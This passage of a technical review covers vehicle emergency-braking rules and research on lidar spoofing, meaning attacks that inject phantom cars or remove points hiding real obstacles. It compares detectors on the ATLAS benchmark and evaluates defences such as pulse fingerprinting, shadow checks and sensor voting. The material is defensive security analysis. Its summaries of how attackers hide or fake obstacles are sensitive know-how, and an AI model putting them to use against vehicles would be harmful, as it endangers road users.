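Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the no-contact requirement, arguing that it would force them to make their systems too sensitive. NHTSA rejected the request in November 2024 in a second document titled *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, submitted a simulation in which a car had to respond within 0.35 s to avoid the child emerging from behind parked cars. A driver behind the car could not react that fast, so the Alliance expected rear-end crashes if a system that fast braked by mistake. The short deadline also leaves little time to filter out phantoms, since confirming an obstacle over three scans could take more than half of the 0.35 s.

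NHTSA called the carmakers' concern about false braking speculative. They had provided no data showing that false braking would increase, and NHTSA knew of none. Its own analysis assumed that the rate of false braking would stay the same. It added that the rule's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs, so a few more rear-end crashes were unlikely to make the costs exceed the benefits.

The carmakers' argument holds if detectors stay the same, so NHTSA was in effect counting on them to improve. The ratio of benefits to costs is a weaker reply than it looks because it covers the whole rule, whereas Toyota and Volkswagen had asked for a narrower change that would let a car pass if it touched the target at no more than about 10 km/h.

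NHTSA estimated that that change would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and one more death among pedestrians each year. It valued this loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the rule's benefits from pedestrian braking. Collisions between cars would add some further loss, which NHTSA could estimate only roughly. Extra phantoms could therefore justify the carmakers' alternative while doing much less harm than it would take to make the whole rule a mistake. Nobody had estimated that harm, so the figures do not show whether the alternative would be better. NHTSA also objected to the alternative regardless of the figures, because it considers hitting a person unacceptable at any speed.

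### A proposed delay to 2031

Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. Its announcement is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the change is not yet final. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal is officially published.

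In 2024, NHTSA argued that the tests were achievable because one vehicle had already avoided contact in almost all of them and others were improving quickly. It now reports that 2025 models had difficulty at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. It is also asking for data on false braking, after citing the lack of such data against the carmakers in 2024.

*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road-safety group that calls the delay "particularly confounding" when the government is trying to speed up deployment of self-driving vehicles. An industry lawsuit against the standard is also on hold, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

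The delay would affect how well emergency braking has to work more than whether cars have it. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to put it in nearly all their US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. But that promise covers only low-speed braking, and most deaths occur at higher speeds.

### UN Regulation 152 and Euro NCAP

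Many countries outside the US, including Japan and the members of the European Union, apply vehicle rules written at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans. According to the regulation, approval tests cannot include every traffic condition, and false braking should not be so common that drivers want to switch the system off.

Regulation 152 is more tolerant of misses than the US standard. At higher test speeds, a car can pass by slowing down enough before it hits the target. The car normally does each test twice and may repeat it once after a failure. Within each category, up to 10% of runs with car or pedestrian targets may fail, and up to 20% of runs with bicycle targets. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a maximum miss rate, but it covers only a limited set of test-track runs in which nobody interferes with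 the sensors.

For phantoms, the UN regulation lists scenarios in which the system should not react, as part of a broader assessment of the manufacturer's design. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the original scenarios came from a rule for heavy vehicles on main roads, and nobody had checked that they suited cars in cities. A revised set took effect in September 2021. NHTSA considered the UN scenarios for curved roads and turning vehicles relevant to real driving, but decided against adding them to its own two tests.

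UN delegates were still discussing both errors in September 2025. France submitted a paper on false activation (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN Regulation No. 152*), and Germany proposed work on detecting pedestrians at night (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations*, 2025).

Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe. It cannot legally keep a car off the market, but its ratings influence how manufacturers design cars. A suppliers' group told NHTSA that Euro NCAP had no false-activation test because a manufacturer could program a car to pass any particular one. The same objection applies to the two US tests. Euro NCAP's draft 2026 protocol, *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2024), divides test scenarios into those with cars and motorcycles and those with pedestrians and cyclists, and has no separate chapter for false activation. An appendix on "robustness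 layers" varies the conditions of the standard scenarios, which makes it harder to tune a car to a few exact tests.

### Rules for automated driving

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Countries first approved it for speeds up to 60 km/h and later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system must not cause a collision that was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. In some situations, such as when another car cuts in, a collision counts as preventable if a competent, careful human driver could have avoided it.

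The regulation's track tests include stationary vehicles and pedestrians in the lane, so they can reveal a missed obstacle. The regulation sets no maximum rate of needless braking. It also requires that cyber-attacks not impair the system, but manufacturers demonstrate this by complying with a separate cybersecurity regulation. The track tests do not include an attack.

UNECE scheduled a broader set of rules on automated driving systems for adoption in 2026. These rely less on fixed tests and require the manufacturer to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities check the safety case through audits, track tests and road tests, and the manufacturer reports on the vehicles once they are in use. A safety case could include miss and phantom rates under attack, but the rules don't set a limit for either.

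### Fog under one standard, attacks under another

ISO 21448 is one of two international standards that guide much of the engineering behind these approvals. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate for the situation, such as when a lidar with no broken parts misses a pedestrian in fog. Developers look for conditions that trigger such errors, decide how much risk is acceptable, and gather evidence that the vehicle stays within that limit. They can express the limit as a rate of misses or phantoms, but they choose the number themselves.

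ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers identify possible attacks, rate how feasible and harmful each would be, and decide which risks to reduce. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each type of vehicle and test whether their protections work. The regulation's list of threats includes interference with sensors, so the regulation covers lidar spoofing, but it does not specify a spoofing test or a maximum error rate.

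NHTSA considered accepting records of work under ISO 21448 and similar standards instead of its two false-activation tests. It decided to keep testing finished vehicles, although it thought following such standards in good faith would probably make vehicles safer.

The division between the standards makes sense for organising engineering work, but fog and a removal attack can both leave a detector with almost no lidar points on a pedestrian. One team may measure how often the detector misses that pedestrian in fog, while another rates the attack as difficult and therefore low in risk. The manufacturer could then satisfy both standards without measuring how often its detector misses the pedestrian during an attack.

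## Do detectors that resist hidden obstacles also resist phantoms?

In the main test so far, they do not. ATLAS, a benchmark published by Zhang and colleagues in June 2026 (a different team from the one that surveyed 121 attack papers), exposed nine lidar detectors to simulated removal and injection attacks. The detectors that best withstood removal were generally the most vulnerable to phantoms, so choosing a detector for its resistance to one attack could leave a vehicle more exposed to the other. The benchmark's scoring method probably explains some, but not all, of this pattern.

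### How the benchmark works

The team took 195 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, each about 20 seconds long, and altered the point clouds in software. They made twelve versions, six with phantoms and six with points removed, totaling more than 460,000 point clouds. The simulated attack switches on and off every 32 scans (3.2 seconds), so it affects about half the scans in each version.

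In the injection versions, the software copies the recorded points of a real car onto the road ahead. The phantom has 100 to 1,000 points, depending on the setting, and blocks the lidar's view of whatever is behind it. It either stays at one spot on the road, like a parked car, or keeps a fixed distance from the moving vehicle.

The removal versions delete points from a slice of the lidar's view, 10 to 60 degrees wide and centred on a real car. The slice loses 90% to 100% of its points, a range taken from Sato and colleagues' measurements. The simulated attack fails in some scans, as it did on the road, but the benchmark scores only the scans in which it worked. The removal results therefore show how well a detector works once an attack has altered its input, and would overstate how often an attacker succeeds on a real road.

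Five of the detectors use one scan at a time: CenterPoint, CenterFormer, DSVT, PHiM and LoGoNet, which also uses camera images. The other four combine several scans. CenterPoint-4f pools the points from four scans, the two versions of MSF use four and eight, and PTT uses a history of 32 scans.

Several of the nine detectors build on CenterPoint. *MSF* (2023) and *PTT* (2023) both describe detectors that refine boxes proposed by a four-scan CenterPoint. The detector in *DSVT* (2023) keeps CenterPoint's framework but changes how the network processes the points. PHiM, introduced in *Towards Streaming LiDAR Object Detection with Point Clouds as Egocentric Sequences* (2025), uses CenterPoint's final stage. Because of this overlap, the nine results are weaker evidence of a general rule than nine independent results would be.

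ATLAS measures each attack by its attack success rate (ASR):

Injection ASR = scans with a matching box on the phantom / scans with a phantom

Removal ASR = scans with no matching box on the real car / scans in which the attack removed its points

A box matches if its IoU with the reference box is at least 0.7.

### Opposite rankings

The table below covers the hardest injection setting, a parked phantom with 500 to 1,000 points, and the widest removal setting, a 60-degree slice. Clean mAP measures accuracy without an attack at the harder of Waymo's two difficulty levels, which includes objects with very few points.

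| Detector | Scans used | Clean mAP | Injection ASR | Removal ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| LoGoNet | 1, plus cameras | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |

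Zhang and colleagues also ranked the detectors by their average resistance to each attack across all the settings. Detectors that ranked higher against one attack tended to rank lower against the other. The R² was 0.87, which means a straight line fitted to one ranking accounts for 87% of the variation in the other.

The detectors differ little at the extremes. When the phantom had only 100 to 200 points and moved with the vehicle, every detector reported it in 7% to 14% of scans. When the attack removed all the points in a 20-degree slice, every detector missed the car in 94% to 100% of scans. The 60-degree slice is the widest, but it keeps about a tenth of its points, which a good detector can still use. CenterPoint's 77% there is close to the roughly 80% that Sato and colleagues measured for a pedestrian who had lost about 90% of their points.

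The team concludes that detectors with better clean accuracy resist removal better but are more vulnerable to phantoms. However, the number of scans a detector uses fits the results better than its accuracy does. In the two settings in the table, clean mAP accounts for a little over half of the variation in each success rate, while whether a detector uses one scan or several accounts for nearly 90%. DSVT, a single-scan detector, is almost as accurate as the multi-scan detectors MSF and PTT, but its errors under attack resemble those of the other single-scan detectors.

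DSVT's clean score may be slightly too high. It is identical to the score in the original DSVT paper, and it falls by 1.9 points under the weakest phantoms, while no other detector loses more than 1.0. But even with a clean score of 72.1, which is what it scored under that attack, DSVT would be well ahead of CenterPoint-4f, which reported the parked phantom more often (45% against DSVT's 37%).

Some of the other clean scores in ATLAS look low. PHiM scored 68.7 there but 72.1 in its own paper, which also reports 69.8 for CenterPoint, compared with 65.7 in ATLAS. Better-trained copies of the detectors might rank differently. ATLAS also reports only one result per detector in each setting and doesn't estimate how much retraining would change it.

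Pooling scans could plausibly make a detector both more resistant to hidden obstacles and more vulnerable to phantoms, because it makes any lasting object easier to detect, whether or not it is real. When a detector combines four scans, a stationary car that keeps a tenth of its points in each scan has up to four-tenths of its usual number, and a phantom with 500 points per scan has up to 2,000. Going from one scan to four cut CenterPoint's removal ASR from 77% to 59% and raised its injection ASR from 32% to 45%.

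A longer scan history can make a detector more prone to phantoms without making it much more resistant to removal attacks. MSF detected the parked phantom in 46% of scans with a four-scan history and 54% with an eight-scan history, while its removal ASR barely changed.

### A different set of attacks

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, also found that a detector's resistance to one attack was a poor predictor of its resistance to another. They tested four detectors, including CenterPoint, with attacks that added, deleted or shifted points in software. Most of these attacks used knowledge of the detector's internals, which an attacker with access only to the sensor would not have.

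On nuScenes, adding points cut average precision for cars by 85% for PointPillars, a 2019 detector that groups points into vertical columns, but by only 4% for CenterPoint, which used small 3D cells. Shifting points hurt CenterPoint more, lowering its average precision by 66%, compared with 10% for PointPillars.

This supports testing attacks separately, but it does not demonstrate the ATLAS pattern a second time. The added points were meant to make detectors miss real objects, not to create phantom cars, and most of the resulting errors were misses. FocalFormer3D, the most accurate of the four detectors, also lost only 8% to added points.

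### Why mAP barely changes

MSF-8f reported the parked phantom in 54% of the scans that contained it, but its mAP fell only from 74.4 to 74.1. Someone comparing detectors by mAP alone would hardly notice the attack.

This is because mAP pools every object in every scan. Suppose a detector correctly reports 20 vehicles per scan and wrongly reports two. If a phantom is present in half of the scans and the detector reports it 54% of the time, it adds about 0.27 false boxes per scan, and precision for vehicles falls from 90.9% to 89.8%. Averaging over Waymo's three classes (vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists) shrinks the loss to about 0.4 points, even if the phantom is directly in front of the self-driving vehicle.

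Removal lowers mAP more, partly because a wide slice also hides cars that the attack did not target. When the slice widened from 20 to 60 degrees, CenterPoint's removal ASR fell from 100% to 77%, but its mAP also fell, from 62.4 to 60.7. ASR does not reflect the added damage to the rest of the scene because it measures only whether the target was hidden.

### Confident phantoms and doubtful cars

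Raising the score threshold would not be an easy remedy, because for most detectors and injection settings, at least 20% of the reported phantoms scored above 0.7 (25% according to a figure caption in the same paper). PHiM was an exception, giving mostly scores below 0.4 when the phantom moved with the vehicle. Phantoms with more points scored higher.

In most removal attack settings, fewer than 20% of the real cars that a detector still found scored above 0.7, and most scored far lower than they had without the attack. In those settings, a threshold of 0.7 would therefore discard over 80% of the real cars still detected, while keeping at least 20% of the phantoms.

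Seven of the nine detectors in the table reported the phantom more often than the real car. CenterPoint, for example, reported the phantom in 32% of scans and the car in 23%. This is not very surprising, because the phantom had several hundred points and the car had lost about nine-tenths of its own. A lower threshold would therefore be a poor way to recover the hidden cars, since the phantoms often resemble cars more closely than the hidden cars do.

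### Reliance on the latest scan

A detector could in principle use earlier scans to detect that a car has vanished too suddenly, but the multi-scan detectors in ATLAS make little use of them for this. In one removal setting, CenterPoint-4f missed the car in about 47% of cases when the attack affected only the latest of its four scans, and in about 90% when it affected all four. After one clean scan, the rate dropped to about 15%, although the other three scans were still corrupted. PTT's miss rate similarly fell from about 85% to 10% after one clean scan, with 31 attacked scans still in its history.

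Phantoms also faded soon after an injection attack ended. An attacker therefore has to keep corrupting new scans, and the vehicle may recover whenever the attack is interrupted. But a history of clean scans gives only partial protection when an attack begins, and a four-scan memory is fully corrupted after 0.4 seconds.

### Did training on pasted objects cause it?

Zhang and colleagues suspect ground-truth sampling, a common training method. Training recordings contain few examples of some objects, so developers cut out the points of labelled objects and paste them into other scenes. According to *Real3D-Aug* (2022), the method was introduced with SECOND, an earlier detector. The method removes a pasted object that collides with another, but it does not check whether the lidar could have seen the object in its new position. *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022)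 notes that pasted cars can end up inside a wall or behind a building.

A phantom in ATLAS is also a real car's points copied into a scene where that car never was. If a detector has learned from thousands of pasted cars to report car-shaped points regardless of their surroundings, it might well report the phantom too.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the team did not train the same detector with and without pasting and then attack both versions. In their one related experiment, adding a memory module to PHiM made it report phantoms more often in five of six settings. They argue that accumulated errors from earlier scans are unlikely to explain this, which leaves pasting as the likely cause. But the module also raised PHiM's clean mAP from 49.0 to 54.3, so it may simply have made the network better at finding anything shaped like a car.

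The closest direct evidence comes from Ruppel, Faion and colleagues (2023), in *Group Regression for Query Based Object Detection and Tracking*. They trained a lidar detector on nuScenes for 35 rounds with pasting, then for five more without it. Mean average precision rose from 0.339 to 0.384 for one version of the detector and from 0.329 to 0.380 for another. They attribute the gain to fewer false positives, because the last rounds used more realistic scenes. The detector's predictions about what an object was, or whether it was there, also changed about half as often from one layer of the network to the next.

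That fits the idea that pasting makes a detector too ready to report objects, but nobody attacked these detectors. Pasting had a different side effect in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (2024), where it reduced accuracy for cars when detectors trained on Waymo data were tested on nuScenes. This suggests that the detectors had learned the patterns of one sensor too closely.

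Pasting also doesn't easily explain why the detectors differ. If all nine trained on pasted cars, they should all be somewhat prone to phantoms, and something else must make MSF-8f more prone than CenterPoint. The team suggests that more capable networks may learn the wrong pattern more thoroughly. Pooling scans is a simpler explanation for most of the gap, though both could contribute.

### How scoring could produce the pattern

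The two success rates score the same event in opposite ways, because a matching box makes an injection succeed and a removal fail. Anything that makes a detector produce more matching boxes will raise its injection ASR and lower its removal ASR. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. It is an inference from their definitions, and the numbers in the following example are invented:

| Imaginary detector | Reports the phantom | Reports the attacked car | Boxes that reach 0.7 IoU | Injection ASR | Removal ASR |
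|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 50% | 60% | 36% | 70% |
| Better box placement | 60% | 50% | 80% | 48% | 60% |
| Lower score threshold | 75% | 65% | 60% | 45% | 61% |

Placing boxes more accurately moves the two rates in opposite directions, by 12 and 10 points, even though the detector finds the same number of phantoms and cars. Lowering the threshold has a similar effect and requires no change to the network. Either would look like the trade-off in ATLAS.

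Better box placement is a realistic concern because Waymo's mAP uses the same kind of overlap test for vehicles, so accurate boxes also raise clean mAP. A detector could then appear more accurate, more resistant to removal and more vulnerable to phantoms just because it places boxes more accurately.

The results also depend on the score threshold for counting a box, which ATLAS does not specify. If very low-scoring boxes count, the benchmark will report more phantoms and fewer misses than a vehicle with a stricter threshold would experience. Chandorkar and colleagues counted a correctly classified object as lost if its score fell below a set threshold, and raising that threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 increased the average success rate of four attacks by 4 to 6 points. Several neighbouring detectors in the ATLAS table differ by no more than that.

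Removal ASR can also include cars that the detector would have missed anyway. Suppose an attack hides 60% of the cars that a detector normally finds. If the detector already misses 20% of cars, its removal ASR is 68%. If it misses only 10%, its removal ASR is 64%, even though the attack is equally effective. ATLAS does not report how often each detector misses the targeted cars without an attack, so readers cannot correct for this.

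Chandorkar and colleagues avoid this bias by excluding objects that the detector missed on clean data. In their tests, the resulting rates differed from the usual ones by at most 2 points at a threshold of 0.15, so the bias may be small. But they also counted weak detections as losses. This raises the rate while the exclusion lowers it, so the two changes may partly cancel.

Scoring probably doesn't explain everything. In the two settings in the table, PTT did better than MSF-8f against both attacks, which changing the threshold alone could not achieve. High-scoring phantoms would also pass most reasonable thresholds. The opposite rankings suggest that detectors differ in how readily they report car-like points. They are weaker evidence that resisting one attack makes a detector vulnerable to the other.

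### Phantoms that could brake the car but do not count

A vehicle can respond to a detected box even if the box fails the overlap test. If a detector reports a phantom car with the right size and heading but one metre too close, the IoU is about 0.64. This is below the 0.7 threshold, so the injection counts as a failure, although the vehicle could still brake hard. If an attack causes the same error in the box for a real car, the car counts as successfully removed. The 0.7 threshold therefore tends to understate phantoms and overstate misses.

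Other counted phantoms might not cause braking, because ATLAS places them up to 3 m to either side of the vehicle's centreline, so some would be in the next lane.

The rates are also averages over scans, and a tracker may require several detections in a row before it confirms an object. If it needed three, and detections in different scans were independent, a phantom detected in 32% of scans would be confirmed at some point in about half of the 32-scan attacks, and one detected in 54% of scans would be confirmed in about 96% of them. If the detector instead reported some phantoms in every scan and others in none, phantoms would be confirmed in 32% and 54% of attacks. Both cases are consistent with the same success rates, but they have quite different consequences for braking.

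ATLAS also assumes more control over injected points than anyone has demonstrated on most newer lidars. Its removal settings are based on more recent measurements, but the attacks are still simulated, and the team lists tests with real attack equipment as future work. The attacks add or hide only vehicles, so the results do not cover phantom or hidden pedestrians.

### A comparison at matched thresholds

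A fairer test would set each detector's threshold so that all nine missed the same share of real cars on clean data. The researchers could then run both attacks again and count any box that would affect the vehicle's path, however loosely it fitted. If the gap between CenterPoint and MSF-8f mostly disappeared, the original rankings would largely reflect threshold settings and box placement.

Repeating this at many thresholds would give each detector a version of the ROC curve, with phantoms reported on one axis and attacked cars found on the other. A detector whose curve lay above another's would be the better choice against both attacks.

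*ATLAS-nuScenes*, a version of the benchmark for a second dataset, partly addresses this. It counts a match at an IoU of 0.3, so the predicted box for a 4.5 m car can be off by about 2.4 m along the car's length, compared with 0.8 m under the stricter rule. Accurate placement should therefore matter less. But its scoring instructions set no score threshold. It also contains only attacked scans, so researchers would need the original nuScenes recordings to match the detectors on clean data first.

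## Do defences reduce both errors or exchange one for the other?

Most defences against lidar interference mainly reduce one type of error, and some increase the other. For example, software that filters out phantom obstacles usually rejects some real ones too. The defences with the best chance of reducing both errors rely on something the attacker has not corrupted, such as a pulse pattern known only to the sensor, or a second kind of sensor.

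### Protections inside the sensor

After testing nine lidars, Sato and colleagues rated timing randomisation highly against both phantoms and removal. They recommended it for all future lidars because it does not reduce range or endanger eyes. The high rating fits their measurements for phantoms, since randomisation prevented them from choosing a phantom's shape, but it looks too generous for removal. Randomisation cut the success of simulated removal attacks by 35% on average, but a simulated vehicle at 40 km/h still hit a stationary car in every trial when the attack covered enough of the approach. In the later road tests, an attack also hid a pedestrian from a lidar with randomised timing.

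Pulse fingerprinting did better in the same simulated drives, with no crashes in 70 attacked trials. The attack sometimes fooled the detector, but probably not often enough to make the tracker lose the car. That result is out of date because the newer attack published in 2025 removed nearly all the points from the same sensor model in the laboratory.

A more complex fingerprint would be harder to imitate but would need more pulses per measurement. Eye-safety limits cap the total laser power, so each of N pulses can have only 1/N of it, and Sato and colleagues estimate that range falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N. A lidar with a range of 200 m using one pulse would have a range of about 141 m with two and 100 m with four. It would miss fewer objects during an attack but would miss distant objects on every drive.

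The prototype in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* adds complexity by randomly varying the interval between its two pulses and their relative strength, rather than by sending more pulses. Both pulses travel the same path and weaken equally, so a real echo keeps the original strength ratio. In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 m away, a removal attack spoiled every measurement without this check and 27% with it. Keeping 73% of the points would probably be enough for detection, since the detector in the road tests had to lose at least 95% of its points before it failed almost every time.

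The prototype has not yet done this in real time. Its developers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards. They tested the check only against removal attacks. It should also reject false points that lack the right pattern, but its effect on phantoms has not been measured.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* describes a way to recover the real points after an attack masks them. Many lidars use several receivers at once. Interfering light reaches all of them together, but real reflections arrive at different times because they come from objects at different distances. A neural network uses this difference to reconstruct the original point cloud, reportedly with a high success rate. A network that fills in missing points could also add false ones, so a full test would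 need to count phantom objects as well as recovered ones.

### Checking whether an object is physically plausible

Other defences leave the sensor unchanged and look for reported objects that are inconsistent with how lidar works. A real car blocks laser light, so few points should appear behind it. CARLO, a check introduced in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), measures how much of a reported box the light passed through and how many points lie behind it. Phantoms made of up to about 200 points let most of the light through.

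On KITTI recordings, CARLO cut the success rate of phantom attacks from more than 95% to less than 9.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were phantoms. It also slightly improved ordinary detection by removing false detections that no attack had caused, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle.

The real vehicles that CARLO wrongly rejected were all at least 40 m away, and its developers argue that vehicles at that distance do not affect immediate driving. That is reasonable in a city, but a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 63 m to stop, assuming the braking and 0.3 s delay from the earlier example. The 99.5% figure comes from a test with phantoms added to every scan. Without an attack, real vehicles would make up a larger share of the rejections because there would be no spoofed phantoms to reject.

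In *ADoPT*, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested CARLO on nuScenes and got a much worse result. It flagged 48% to 54% of attacked scans, but also 47% to 48% of clean ones, so it was hardly better than guessing. Part of the gap may come from counting scans instead of objects. If a check wrongly flags 2% of real objects and a scan contains 30 of them, 45% of clean scans will have at least one false flag. The nuScenes lidar also has 32 beams, while KITTI's has 64, so real objects return fewer points and may look more like phantoms.

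*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) describes a check for the empty shadow that a real object should leave behind it in the lidar data. The check caught 94% of phantom cars, pedestrians and cyclists in 600 altered KITTI scenes, but it also flagged 6.9% of real objects as phantoms. This typically happened when a larger object behind the real one put points in its shadow. The developers consider these errors less serious because the check still accepts the larger object. But accepting the larger object would not help a pedestrian who steps out in front of a lorry parked beside the lane, because the lorry gives the vehicle no reason to stop.

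If the software deleted every object this check flagged, a detector that already missed 10% of real objects would miss about 16%. Under the earlier invented assumption that a miss does as much harm as 100 phantoms, deleting flagged objects would be worthwhile only if the detector reported more than seven phantoms for every real obstacle.

Cho and colleagues' own method, ADoPT, predicts where the points from the previous ten scans should be now and flags any cluster that doesn't match those predictions. It caught 85% to 98% of attacked scans, depending on the type of phantom, and flagged 4.5% to 9.3% of clean ones. At ten scans a second, even a 4.5% rate would mean a false alarm about every two seconds.

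ADoPT also took 2.1 s to process a scan, during which a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 35 m. A faster version took 0.7 s but kept only about 87% of the accuracy. Even an instant version would have to tell a phantom from a pedestrian who has just emerged from behind a van, and neither would appear in earlier scans. ADoPT does not yet address removal attacks.

The published rates are hard to compare because the studies count different things:

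| Check | What the rates count | Share of attacks caught | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO, developers' test | Objects | About 95% | Up to 0.5% of all rejections |
| CARLO, Cho and colleagues' test | Scans | 48–54% | 47–48% of clean scans |
| Shadow-Catcher | Objects | 94% | 6.9% of real objects |
| ADoPT | Scans | 85–98% | 4.5–9.3% of clean scans |

These checks can also give an attacker a new way to cause misses. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that false points can lead CARLO to reject a real object. CARLO also gave almost no protection against phantoms 30 m away, but its developers had tested it only on phantoms 5 to 8 m ahead. Shadow-Catcher's developers added a second stage to recognise real objects whose shadows an attacker has disturbed. In simulation, it resisted attackers limited to fewer than 200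 false points.

Sato and colleagues point out that CARLO and Shadow-Catcher both assume an attacker cannot place enough points accurately enough to imitate a real object. That assumption failed only on the 2016 lidar they tested, so both defences may be more useful on newer sensors, where phantoms are already harder to create.

A narrower check can have far fewer side effects. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) addresses phantoms that appear when the lidar's own light reflects off a mirror onto a real object. Pulse fingerprinting cannot reject these because the light is genuine. MirrorGuard looks for dim objects that appear to lie behind a flat, opaque surface, where the lidar could not detect anything directly. On nine real recordings, it removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the 22.9 million other points.

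In simulated drives with Autoware, the unprotected vehicle stopped for a phantom and a following car hit it from behind. With MirrorGuard, the vehicle did not stop for the phantom and there was no crash. However, MirrorGuard holds points in suspicious directions for a few scans to confirm them, so the detector could receive points from a real obstacle there slightly late. MirrorGuard does not help detect objects that an attack has hidden.

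### Memory and retraining

Memory might help defend against removal, because a car that was there a moment ago is probably still there. The memory module that Zhang and colleagues added to PHiM in ATLAS is a partial test of this idea. It predicts which parts of the scene should contain something, averages that prediction with the current observation, and discards low-confidence areas.

In the widest removal setting, the module lowered the attack success rate from 87% to 82%. It made almost no difference when the attack deleted every point in a 20-degree slice (99.90% without the module and 99.87% with it). Across all six removal settings, the module lowered the success rate by an average of 2.0 percentage points. Across the six injection settings, the success rate of phantoms rose by an average of 2.4 points, and by as much as 6 points in one setting.

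The number of errors exchanged is nearly even, though the exchange could still be worthwhile if misses do far more harm than phantom obstacles. The differences are small, and the team reports only one result for each version, trained on a twentieth of the Waymo data. PHiM processes each scan in sectors, and the module predicts from other sectors of the same scan, so it has no record of whether a car was there a second earlier. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about memory that lasts from one scan to the next.

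Retraining can shift the balance the other way, towards fewer phantoms but more missed obstacles. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* also describes a redesigned detector that first judges each point from the lidar's viewpoint, which makes gaps and blocked views easier to recognise. The average success rate of phantom attacks fell from 80% to about 2.3%. Average precision for cars rated moderately difficult to detect also fell, from 76.9 to 74.1 in one version and from 78.6 to 76.6 in another. According to the paper, this means a few more misses, but better training should recover the loss.

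Training data also affects both errors. Sato and colleagues found that detectors trained on nuScenes or Lyft recordings generally resisted removal attacks better than those trained on Waymo recordings, but were more easily fooled by phantoms. Some of the nuScenes and Lyft detectors could recognise a car from as few as ten points. This helps them detect a real car when an attack has removed most of its points, but it also lets an attacker create a phantom car with very few false points.

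### Combining sensors

A second sensor can reduce either error, depending on how the software combines the two sensors' reports. Suppose a lidar and a camera each miss 10% of obstacles and each report a phantom on 1% of clear scans, with independent errors.

Two sensors might each miss 10% of obstacles and report a phantom 1% of the time, with independent errors. If the vehicle brakes only when both report an obstacle, the miss rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and the phantom rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If one report is enough, the miss rate falls to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, but the phantom rate rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%.

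Adding a radar with the same error rates allows a majority vote, in which the vehicle brakes if at least two of the three sensors report an obstacle. It then misses an obstacle only if at least two sensors do, which happens in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, of cases. The last two columns show what happens when an attack completely deceives one sensor:

| Braking rule | Misses, no attack | Phantoms, no attack | Misses, one sensor deceived | Phantoms, one sensor deceived |
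|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 10% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 19% | 2% |

If a system accepts an obstacle only when both of its sensors report it, an attacker who can hide obstacles from one sensor can cause a miss at will. If the system accepts a report from either sensor, an attacker who can fake an obstacle in one can cause a phantom at will. A majority vote among three sensors withstands both attacks, although its error rates while one sensor is under attack are about twice those of a single undisturbed sensor. When there is no attack, the vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single sensor.

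These figures depend heavily on the sensors' errors being independent. If thick fog hid an obstacle from all three sensors 5% of the time, no voting rule could bring the miss rate below 5%. Three lidars would be a poor substitute for three different kinds of sensor, since one kind of interference might affect all the lidars. Sato and colleagues consider a mix of sensors a possible mitigation but "far from being sufficient as a defense", partly because researchers have found weaknesses in cameras and radars too.

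Real sensors also disagree without any attack. In the example, the lidar and camera disagree on 18% of real obstacles. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) reports that LIFE, a check that compares objects found by the camera with those found by the lidar, caught about 80% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 26% when vehicles shared sensor data. Many of the false alarms came from distant objects that one detector had detected inaccurately.

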